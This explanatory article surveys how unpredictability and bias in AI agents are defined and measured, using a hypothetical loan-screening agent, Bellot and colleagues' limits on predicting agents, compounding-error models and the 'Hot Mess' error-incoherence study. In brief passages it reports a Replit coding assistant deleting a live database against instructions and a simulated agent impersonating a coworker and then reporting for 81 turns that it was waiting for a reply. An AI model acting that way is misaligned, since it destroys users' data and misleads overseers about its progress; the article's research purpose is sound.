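# Unpredictability and bias in autonomous AI agents, and how they are measured

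## What unpredictability and bias mean in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or an email account, and acting on the results. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, attributes nearly half of the tool calls on the company's public interface to software engineering. Customer service, sales and finance each account for a few percentage points. An agent is unpredictable when nobody can tell in advance what it will do. It is biased when a feature that should not matter, such as a person's race or a product's place on a page, consistently shifts its decisions in one direction. An agent can have either fault without the other, and a test that catches one can miss the other.

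Human judgement has the same two faults. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein picture teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but off the bull's-eye, so after five shots an observer could predict roughly where the next would land, which isn't possible with a team whose shots are scattered. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, had earlier described the cost of inconsistent decisions by professionals such as loan underwriters, whose employers expect them to treat identical cases alike.

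A lender can reset an AI agent and give it the same case again, which isn't possible with a human underwriter. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes an agent's choice as a function of its instructions, the data and a random element. Anyone can therefore estimate how often an agent makes a given choice by running it repeatedly with the same instructions and data. The paper is about agents that analyse research data, but the description applies equally well to an agent assessing a loan file.

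### A loan agent, step by step

Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and for its own count it took any AI system with tools that let it act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks for more, namely a loop in which the system acts, observes the outcome and adapts. Suppose a lender builds such a system to screen loan applications. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break the loop into stages, which in this case would go roughly as follows:

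1. The model receives the application, the lending policy and a list of the available tools.
2. It generates text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text might be a request for the applicant's credit record.
3. Software around the model parses the text into an action and queries the credit bureau.
4. The record comes back, the software adds it to what the model will read next, and the loop starts again.

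After a few rounds, the model produces a decision instead of another request, and the software files the decision and sends the applicant a letter. One complete attempt, from application to letter, is called a run, and the sequence of actions within it is called the trajectory. Two runs can reach the same decision by different trajectories, for instance if the model checks the applicant's employer in one run but goes straight to the bank statements in the other.

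The scaffold is the software around the model, which supplies the tools, memory, instructions and loop. (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses "scaffold" only for the part that gives access to tools, and "harness" for the part that translates text into actions.) Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, separates systems in which the user drives the loop, the scaffold calls the model at fixed points, or the model selects the tools. A lender could likewise prescribe the order of the checks or let the model choose it, so two lenders with the same model may have quite different agents.

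### Three meanings of unpredictability

Run-to-run variation is the difference in behaviour when the same agent repeats the same task. Some of it comes from text generation, where the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software usually draws one at random. Hydari and Iqbal trace how a small difference grows when one sampled word changes the request, which changes the tool call, so that every later step starts from a different result. Server load and small numerical differences can also shift the probabilities before a token is drawn.

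An agent can be perfectly repeatable and still react to details that carry no information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of rewording an instruction and changing a date format. A loan agent might always give one answer when a file lists income before debts and the opposite answer when the order is reversed. A lender who only repeated runs on the original file would not discover this.

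The remaining sense is failure that nobody could have foreseen. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with six imaginary driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can judge whether to set out. For two of the others, no simple rule identifies the bad trips, even though their average performance is the same.

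An agent can be foreseeable without being repeatable, or the reverse. A loan agent may mishandle the same unusual files on every run, even though nobody can predict which files those will be. If an agent instead tosses a fair coin for each applicant, its individual decisions vary as much as possible, but its total approvals are easy to forecast. Out of 1,000 applicants, it will approve between about 470 and 530 in 95% of batches.

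### Three meanings of bias

Statisticians use "bias" for the part of an error that remains after averaging over many attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way when it divides the errors of AI models into a consistent and a variable part. "Systematic error" is the less confusing name, and it can only be defined relative to a right answer. An agent that underestimates every applicant's chance of repaying by ten percentage points has a systematic error, but it may treat all groups the same.

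Group disparity is a difference in how an agent treats demographic groups whose cases are otherwise the same. Evaluators can measure it by comparing the agent's decisions on such cases, without knowing the correct decisions. An agent that rates one group ten points too high and an equally large group ten points too low has a large disparity, even though its errors cancel in the overall average. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found significant bias of this kind in language models' credit decisions, but acknowledges that lenders do not normally let a language model decide directly.

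The size of a disparity also depends on what the auditor records. In the lending task of *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), the model returns an approval decision and an interest tier from 1 to 5, because a qualified applicant can get the loan and still pay more for it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) records the margin behind each mortgage decision, which is the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "deny". Two groups can have the same approval rate while one of them is much closer to the cutoff between approval and denial.

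A model can be biased by an irrelevant feature that has nothing to do with people, such as an option's position in a list. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) counted how often language models chose option A in a set of two-option questions. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 76% of the time, a small Qwen model 21%, and GPT-4o just under 50%. If the right answers are split evenly between the two positions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Qwen model appear to be biased by position.

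Bias overlaps with sensitivity to irrelevant changes, but bias has a consistent direction. An agent is biased if moving an option up a list nearly always makes the agent more likely to choose it, and erratic if the move sometimes helps the option and sometimes hurts it. Erratic behaviour can also cause disparities between groups when the irrelevant detail correlates with group membership. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) studies a case where groups phrase the same request in different styles, so a model that reacts to style treats the groups differently.

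### Three agents and one rejection letter

In a hypothetical example, three agents screen applicants from two groups, X and Y. The applicants are all equally strong and on the borderline between approval and rejection. For each agent, p is the probability that a run on a given applicant's file ends in approval.

| | Approves X | Approves Y | Repeat runs agree, X | Repeat runs agree, Y | Gap between groups |
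|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100 points |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Agent C | 70% | 50% | 58% | 50% | 20 points |

Two independent runs both approve with probability p² and both reject with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For agent C and group X, that is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. Agreement is lowest, at 50%, when p is 0.5, and reaches 100% when the agent always approves or always rejects, as agent A does in each group. It is the same for p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, so agreement alone cannot show which group an agent favours.

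Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, apply the same quantity, which they call self-consistency, to conventional prediction models. The predictions in their study vary because a model is retrained on resampled data, whereas the loan agents vary between runs of one system, but the same faults appear. Predictions on COMPAS, a real dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, had agent B's fault. Nearly a quarter of the people tested received predictions close to a coin toss, although average differences in error between racial groups were fairly small. On another standard dataset, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women, so unpredictability can also differ between groups, as it does with agent C.

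Suppose a Y applicant receives a rejection letter. Agent A would certainly have sent it, and B and C would each have sent it with probability one half. If the applicant thought the three agents equally likely beforehand, they should now put A at 50% and the others at 25% each, which is too weak to support an accusation. An X applicant who is rejected can rule out A, but not B or C.

More runs on the Y applicant's file would soon show whether A was responsible, but no number of them would separate B from C, because both approve Y applicants half the time. The evidence against C is in how it treats X applicants. Running one X file and one Y file once each would not be enough either, because B and C both give the pair different decisions half the time. B approves only the X applicant in 25% of pairs and only the Y applicant in another 25%, while for C the figures are 35% and 15%. It takes many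 pairs to see that difference.

### Why one repair does not serve for both

A lender worried about inconsistency might run every file five times and take the majority decision. This would reduce variation between runs but would not correct an error that every run shares, so Agent A's decisions would stay the same. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found a similar result when language models emulated individual voters. Claude's runs agreed for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one changed its worst errors by gender and education by at most 0.1 points.

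Agent B would not improve either, since the majority of five coin tosses is as random as a single toss. Cooper and colleagues make the same objection to majority voting in general, because with 101 models a case may go 51 to 50, and two more models might reverse it. They prefer a system that abstains when the votes are too evenly split. A lender using such a system would pass those files to a person.

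The majority vote does harm with agent C. It raises approval for X from 70% to about 84% and leaves Y at 50%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 34, and would approach 50 with a hundred or so runs per file. The vote would also raise agreement between repeat decisions for X from 58% to about 73%, so a lender who tracked only consistency would count the change as a success.

A change that removes group disparity can make an agent unpredictable. If the lender hid every sign of group membership from agent A and the result behaved like agent B, the gap would be gone, but each applicant's decision would depend on chance. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* also raises the concern, based on its analysis of the models' internal processes, that rewritten instructions may mask bias without removing it. The lender therefore needs repeated runs on the same file to measure variation, and many comparisons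 between equivalent X and Y files to measure disparity.

### What several steps add to a single answer

Each of the three agents makes one decision per run, but a real loan agent makes many, such as which records to request, whether to ask for another document, and when to stop. If two runs have a 95% chance of matching at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, they have about a 60% chance of matching at all ten. Hägele and colleagues found that the errors of the models they tested became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

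Small disparities can add up in the same way. If an application must pass four checks, and each passes 95% of X applicants and 90% of Y applicants, about 81% of X and 66% of Y get through. It is less clear whether agents compound bias like this. Morla and colleagues expected disparity to grow as they added structure to the decision, but did not find that pattern. However, each of their tests was a single model call in which no tool ran, so they largely did not test agents running a full loop.

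The agent's environment can also change between runs. A credit bureau may update a record overnight, or a query may time out, so the second run works from different facts. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the model's random draws, does not stop a database row or a web page from changing. A lender who replays runs against a frozen copy of the data measures the agent's own variation, but applicants also face any variation that comes from the live data.

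Finally, some actions cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it examined were irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are rough because Claude classified single calls out of context. A test can average over a hundred runs of a loan file, but an applicant is usually sent a decision after only one.

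## Theoretical limits on predicting an agent

A lender can test a loan agent on thousands of old applications before letting it decide new ones. But the new applicants may differ from the old, for instance if interest rates rise or the lender opens in a region where most people are self-employed. The lender then has to predict the agent's decisions in conditions where nobody has observed it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can be certain of in this situation.

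Bellot and colleagues assume an observer who has unlimited data on the circumstances of each case, the agent's decision and the result, but cannot look inside the agent. The agent picks whichever decision its internal model of the world rates best. They represent this internal model as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of other variables and some unobserved factors. One can use these equations to calculate what usually happens, and also what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value. Bellot and colleagues claim only that the equations track the agent's behaviour, not that the agent literally contains them. They define the agent's "beliefs" as whatever the equations imply.

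An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision available there. An observer can predict a grounded agent in an environment they have watched, because they can tell from the data which decision is best. They may not be able to predict it in a new environment, because models that give the same probabilities in the old environment can give different ones in the new one.

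An agent is weakly predictable in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because no model that fits the data makes that decision the best choice. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Suppose a loan agent can approve an application, reject it or refer it to a person. If an observer could rule out approval for applicants with no income, the agent would be weakly predictable for those applicants, even if the observer couldn't tell whether it would reject or refer them.

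### When an observer can rule out a decision

Theorem 1 in the paper covers a change that fixes some variable at a known value, such as a drug that holds every patient's blood pressure at one level. Across all models that fit the data, the observer compares the lowest average payoff decision 1 could have after the change with the highest decision 2 could have. If decision 1's lowest payoff is greater than decision 2's highest, the agent will not choose decision 2. If no alternative passes this test against decision 2, the observer cannot rule out decision 2.

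In symbols, let payoffs run from 0 to 1. For decision i, mᵢ is the probability that a case has the circumstances of interest and already has the variable at its new value, eᵢ is the average payoff in those cases, and qᵢ is the probability that the variable has some other value. The observer can rule out decision 2 if and only if, for some decision 1,

e₁m₁ / (m₁ + q₁) > (e₂m₂ + q₂) / (m₂ + q₂)

The data do not show how the q cases would turn out after the change. The left side counts them all as failures and the right side as successes, so the test is hard to pass unless the variable was often at its new value beforehand.

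Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, here called S and T. Blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1, and patients fall into five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. The table shows, for two models the agent might have, which types recover now and which would recover if a second drug held everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

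| Patient type | Blood pressure now | Recovers now (S / T) | Model 1, level fixed (S / T) | Model 2, level fixed (S / T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | Level 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | Level 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

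Both models match the present results, so no amount of watching the agent now would tell them apart. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure, an agent with model 1 would choose T and an agent with model 2 would choose S. The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose current blood pressure differs from the level the drug sets.

The preference gap is the difference in expected payoff between two decisions, according to the agent's model. In this example, the smallest possible gap in favour of T is the share of patients who are at level 1 and recover with T, plus the share who are at level 1 and do not recover with S, minus 1. That gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The smallest possible gap in favour of S is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. If either figure were positive, the observer could rule out the other treatment. Both are negative, so the observer can rule out neither.

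Different trial results would not have helped, because only 40% of patients are at level 1, so the sum cannot exceed 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. Suppose instead that 90% of patients were already at level 1. If 80% of all patients were at level 1 and recovered with T, and 60% were at level 1 and did not recover with S, the gap in favour of T would be at least 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, and the observer could rule out S.

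### What changes the bounds

The calculation so far assumes the observer knows exactly what will change and what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also work out the same example with weaker assumptions. A figure of −1 means the data provide no information about the agent's preference.

| Situation | Smallest gap, T over S | Smallest gap, S over T |
|---|---|---|
| Known change, grounded agent, known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
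| The agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a proxy that indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure does | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The agent's goal has no known relation to the real measure | −1 | −1 |
| 90% of new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

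The last row applies to a lender who knows only that the applicants will be different. More observation of the old applicants would not help, but data on the new ones might, and watching the agent in several environments would tighten the bounds.

The theory assumes an agent that consistently chooses the best option according to its model, which Bellot and colleagues acknowledge may not be realistic for all systems. A loan agent that gives different answers to the same file, for example, violates this assumption. Results about what an observer can predict may not hold for such an agent, but results about what an observer cannot predict still do. If an observer cannot rule out a decision by a perfectly consistent agent, they cannot rule it out for a less consistent one on the same evidence. The equations also leave out feedback, which matters when an agent's actions change what it sees next.

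The bounds are more pessimistic than a practical forecast needs to be, because they allow for every model that fits the data, including contrived ones. An observer with good reason to think some models more likely than others could make a useful forecast without being certain.

An observer who can choose the agent's goals can also learn more than one who only watches. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals, an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its choices across those goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond those assumptions. These results don't contradict the medical example, because the observer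 there sees only one goal and one environment. The 2025 paper notes that its theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not how the agent uses it.

### The agent's own view of fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues apply the same approach to fairness. They ask whether, according to the agent's model, the same decision would have had the same expected payoff if the person had belonged to another group. The data show each applicant in only one group, so if the average payoff for the person's actual group is 0.6, the difference could be anything from −0.6 to +0.4. The range always includes zero and is always one point wide. An observer therefore cannot show either that group membership affects the expected payoff in the agent's model or that it has almost no effect.

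The paper's introduction makes the same claim about harm, but its theorem on harm is less bleak. A decision harms someone, in this sense, if they would have been better off under a baseline decision. In the medical example as things stand, T harms a patient who would have recovered with S but does not recover with T. Since S works for 40% of patients and T fails for 40%, the agent's model must put the share harmed somewhere between 0 and 40%. (The formula printed in the theorem gives this range too, but cannot be right in general. If both treatments always worked, it would put the harm at 1 instead of 0.)

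The result on fairness also depends on how fairness is defined. An appendix covers direct discrimination, where group membership changes and everything else about the case stays fixed. Behaviour does narrow the range of possible values for this measure, but the range always includes zero.

An outsider can still measure disparities in decisions or outcomes. In the earlier lending example, Agent A has a gap of 100 points between groups X and Y, whatever its internal model contains. The theorem limits only what an auditor can infer about that internal model from the gap.

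### Foreseeing success without foreseeing moves

An older argument, called Vingean uncertainty, concerns agents more capable than the person trying to predict them. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the argument with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict its moves that well, but they knew that it would try to win, and an opponent could expect to lose without knowing how. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the everyday example of a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport. The passenger may be unable to predict a single turn but can still be confident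 of getting there.

This unpredictability differs from that of a random process. Arbital describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's next move. The observer makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A surprising move suggests that Deep Blue has found something good, but is probably a mistake if RandomBlue made it. A lender who sees an unexpected loan decision therefore needs to know how competent the agent is before deciding whether to worry.

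Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of an agent more intelligent than any human, the person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the starting assumption. The proof would hold even if the person knew the agent's final goals.

The best reply to *Unpredictability of AI* is that safety rarely requires predicting every decision. The subtitle of its journal version refers to predicting "All Actions", and an observer who cannot do that may still predict many of them. For example, a weak chess player can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Bellot and colleagues make the more useful point that weak predictability is already a safety guarantee if an observer can rule out the unsafe decisions. Arbital also rejects the idea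 that people can know nothing about more intelligent agents, and notes that the argument for unpredictability may not hold in very simple, closed settings where people already know the best move.

Foreseeing an agent's success has limits too. It requires knowing what the agent is trying to do, and the table of bounds shows how much an observer loses when that is uncertain. Some outcomes are also beyond anyone's control. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom is as large as the disks the ball bounces between, and no amount of intelligence would let an observer predict the ball's path beyond that point.

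### How small errors compound

Longer tasks also make an agent harder to predict, even when the agent is simple and its goal is clear. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it falls below one half at 69 steps. This chance of success is a different quantity from how much runs vary, which Hägele and colleagues measured separately.

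*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before an agent's chance of completing it falls to a chosen level s. If p is the reliability of each step, that length is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the length from 69 steps to 693. A small change in reliability per step, or a small error in estimating it, therefore makes a large difference to forecasts for long tasks.

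Real agents often violate the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns the best model in one set of tests, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. They then inserted errors into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, so it is not inevitable in language models.

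When errors are not independent, long tasks can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose 90% of runs never go wrong, while the other 10% have a 10% chance of error at every step. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but about 90% of runs complete 100 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what makes them derail. It treats the independence of errors as a useful baseline, not an established law.

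*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared this baseline with results from ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% (0.758⁴) that independence would predict. The average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the predicted 34% or so. A single formula does not fit all the models, though the comparison is rough because a long task may not be equivalent to four short ones and the average combines quite different models.

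Some steps also matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticises the AI researcher Yann LeCun's version of the formula for text generation, which assumes the same chance of error at every token. It cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only nine of an agent's 100 steps could ruin the run, 99% reliability at each of those steps would give a 91% chance of success.

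The assumption that agents never correct their errors is just as doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovery at each step, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that an agent's ability to notice and repair mistakes can matter as much as how often it makes them.

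Agents do not always correct an error, even when they have evidence of it. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated office task in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover.

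## Splitting an agent's errors into systematic and random parts

If a loan agent gets a file wrong in the same way on every run, running it again will not help. If its answers vary, another run may well be right. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error is of each kind, using an identity from statistics:

error = (systematic error)² + variance

Systematic error is the distance between the model's average answer and a target, such as the correct answer to a question. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every run gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if the answers vary but are right on average.

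The paper calls systematic error "bias" in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to unfairness to a group. Statisticians usually estimate the systematic and random parts of error by retraining a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly on the same question.

### How a better agent can score as more incoherent

Suppose a task is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the target is 1. An agent that succeeds with probability p has an average score of p, so its squared systematic error is (1 − p)². Its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this total, so on such a task it equals p, the success rate.

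| Success rate p | Total error | Squared systematic error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

By this measure, the agent that always fails is perfectly coherent, and the agent that succeeds most often is the least coherent. The agent with p = 0.75 is more repeatable than the one with p = 0.5 because its variance is lower. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its systematic error is lower by a larger proportion.

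The measure is more informative over a set of tasks, where it is the total variance divided by the total error. Suppose two agents each succeed on half of their runs across the set. One has an even chance of success on every task, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The other always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its error-incoherence is 0. When each run can only succeed or fail, error-incoherence is also the chance that a fresh run would succeed on the same task as a randomly chosen failed run.

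With more than two possible answers, error-incoherence also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, its error-incoherence under squared error is 0.4. If its errors are split evenly among the three wrong options, its error-incoherence is 0.6, with the same accuracy.

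For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main measure replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a question has two options, and two runs assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct one. The KL version averages them by multiplying instead of adding, giving 0.5 for each option. The systematic part is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the variance is 0.51, so error-incoherence is about 42%.

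The KL version can exaggerate the effect in the table. The paper's calculation replaces zero probabilities with about one in a trillion to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. As a result, an agent that chooses between two options without giving probabilities, and is right 75% of the time, would score almost 1 instead of 0.75. Hägele and colleagues repeated their analysis with squared error and report the same general patterns, so their findings do not depend on using KL.

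### What Hägele and colleagues tested

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

Two of the tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), were multiple-choice. For these, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the instructions and ran each set three times. The variance therefore includes some sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the instructions as well as run-to-run variation.

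SWE-bench Verified comes closest to testing an agent in the sense used here. The model gets a bug report and a command line, and has up to 250 messages and an hour to fix the code. Each unit test, a small automatic check of the code, then passes or fails. The target is for every test to pass, so the two-outcome calculation above applies to each test separately.

The safety questions came from a collection called Model-Written Evals and covered matters such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The target was the answer the collection labels as safe. The researchers also asked these questions without answer options. They had no target for the free-form replies, so they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much the lists varied.

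Thirty samples gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for individual questions. An agent that fails one run in 50 has about a 55% chance of showing no failures in 30 runs. A lender who wanted to know how an agent treats one type of file would need many more runs.

### Longer runs vary more

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length and number of actions for all the main models. The researchers describe this as their most robust finding.

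On SWE-bench, longer tasks had both more error and more error-incoherence. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, and harder tasks might produce more variable errors for reasons other than length. The arithmetic of pass-or-fail scoring cannot explain the increase in error-incoherence, because if all the unit tests were equally hard, a higher failure rate would mean lower error-incoherence.

The researchers then compared each model's attempts at the same question, dividing them into those longer than the median and those shorter. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this gap.

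However, the comparison does not show that longer reasoning causes the variation. A short argument might plausibly lead to only two of a question's four options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. A model might also reason for longer in the runs where it happens to become uncertain.

The paper's own results give a further reason to doubt that length is the cause. When the researchers used the developers' settings to let models reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length made errors more variable, error-incoherence should have risen. An unusually long run is still a reason for a lender to check the result, but forcing the agent to be brief might not make it more consistent.

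*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found weak evidence of a link between denser reasoning and inconsistency within a single run. Among agents that failed, 0.43% of the quarter with the least dense reasoning gave reasons both for waiting and for eating, compared with 1.89% of the quarter with the densest. The correlation was only 0.04, so the density of an agent's reasoning barely helps predict whether it will contradict itself.

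### Larger models are not consistently more or less coherent

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Systematic error fell with size in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hardest questions.

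Google's Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained tiny models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models got larger, their systematic error fell sharply but their variance fell more slowly, so their remaining errors became more incoherent.

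These results give little information about run-to-run variation, because the tiny models always output the most probable next token. A second run from the same starting point would follow the same path. The variance in this experiment is the scatter across 4,096 starting points.

The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the paper's emphasis on settings where larger models are more incoherent. It argues that, as models got larger, coherence stayed the same or increased in most of the experiments, and error-incoherence in Gemma 3 fell on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. The paper's case relies heavily on the tiny optimisers and on a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but this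 is evidence about people's impressions.

The current version of the researchers' blog post fairly describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The results are good evidence that making a model larger will not automatically make its remaining errors more consistent, but they do not show that it will make them less consistent.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports a related trend in how models choose individual tokens. He compared the probabilities that Qwen3 models assigned to each token with those of a stronger Qwen3 model, and split the squared difference into an average gap and a spread around it. Both parts shrank with model size, but the average gap shrank faster, so the spread's share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. These figures measure difference from the stronger model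 rather than from the truth, and the spread is across possible tokens rather than repeated runs.

Chakrabarti's analysis also suggests how a random error can become persistent. Once a model draws an unsupported token, the token stays in the text and the model builds on it. In 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was 1.7 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. A loan agent that misreads an income figure by chance might repeat the mistake for the rest of the run. The error would look systematic to someone reading only that run, but it would count as variance if the agent read the figure correctly in other runs.

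### Variation in newer agents

The models in the Hot Mess experiments are more than a year old. *ScienceIDE* (2026) provides more recent evidence. It gave agents repeated attempts at scientific coding tasks but did not split their errors into systematic and random parts. In 28% of model-task pairs, the first three valid attempts included both a success and a failure. Of 85 tasks, results varied on 33 for Google's Gemini, 29 for Moonshot's Kimi and 8 for OpenAI's Astra.

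These figures allow a rough estimate of the variance. If attempts are independent, the chance of a mixed result in three attempts is 3p(1 − p), which is three times the variance. A mixed rate of 28% therefore implies an average variance of about 0.093. Error-incoherence would then be about 47% if the average failure rate were 20%, and about 16% if the failure rate were 60%.

Astra's average variance would be about 0.03 by the same calculation. That could mean it nearly always succeeds on most tasks, or that it nearly always succeeds on some and nearly always fails on others. Newer agents clearly still vary between runs, but a count of changed outcomes cannot show what share of their errors this variation causes.

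### What "incoherent" does and does not mean

In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" paper switches between this meaning and the technical one. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9% of this model's error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent in the technical sense, but the error is so small that the model could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent.

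One of the paper's researchers replied in the comments that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also distinguished this from two other kinds of coherence, making few errors and making errors that are consistent with each other within a single run. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" for its measure.

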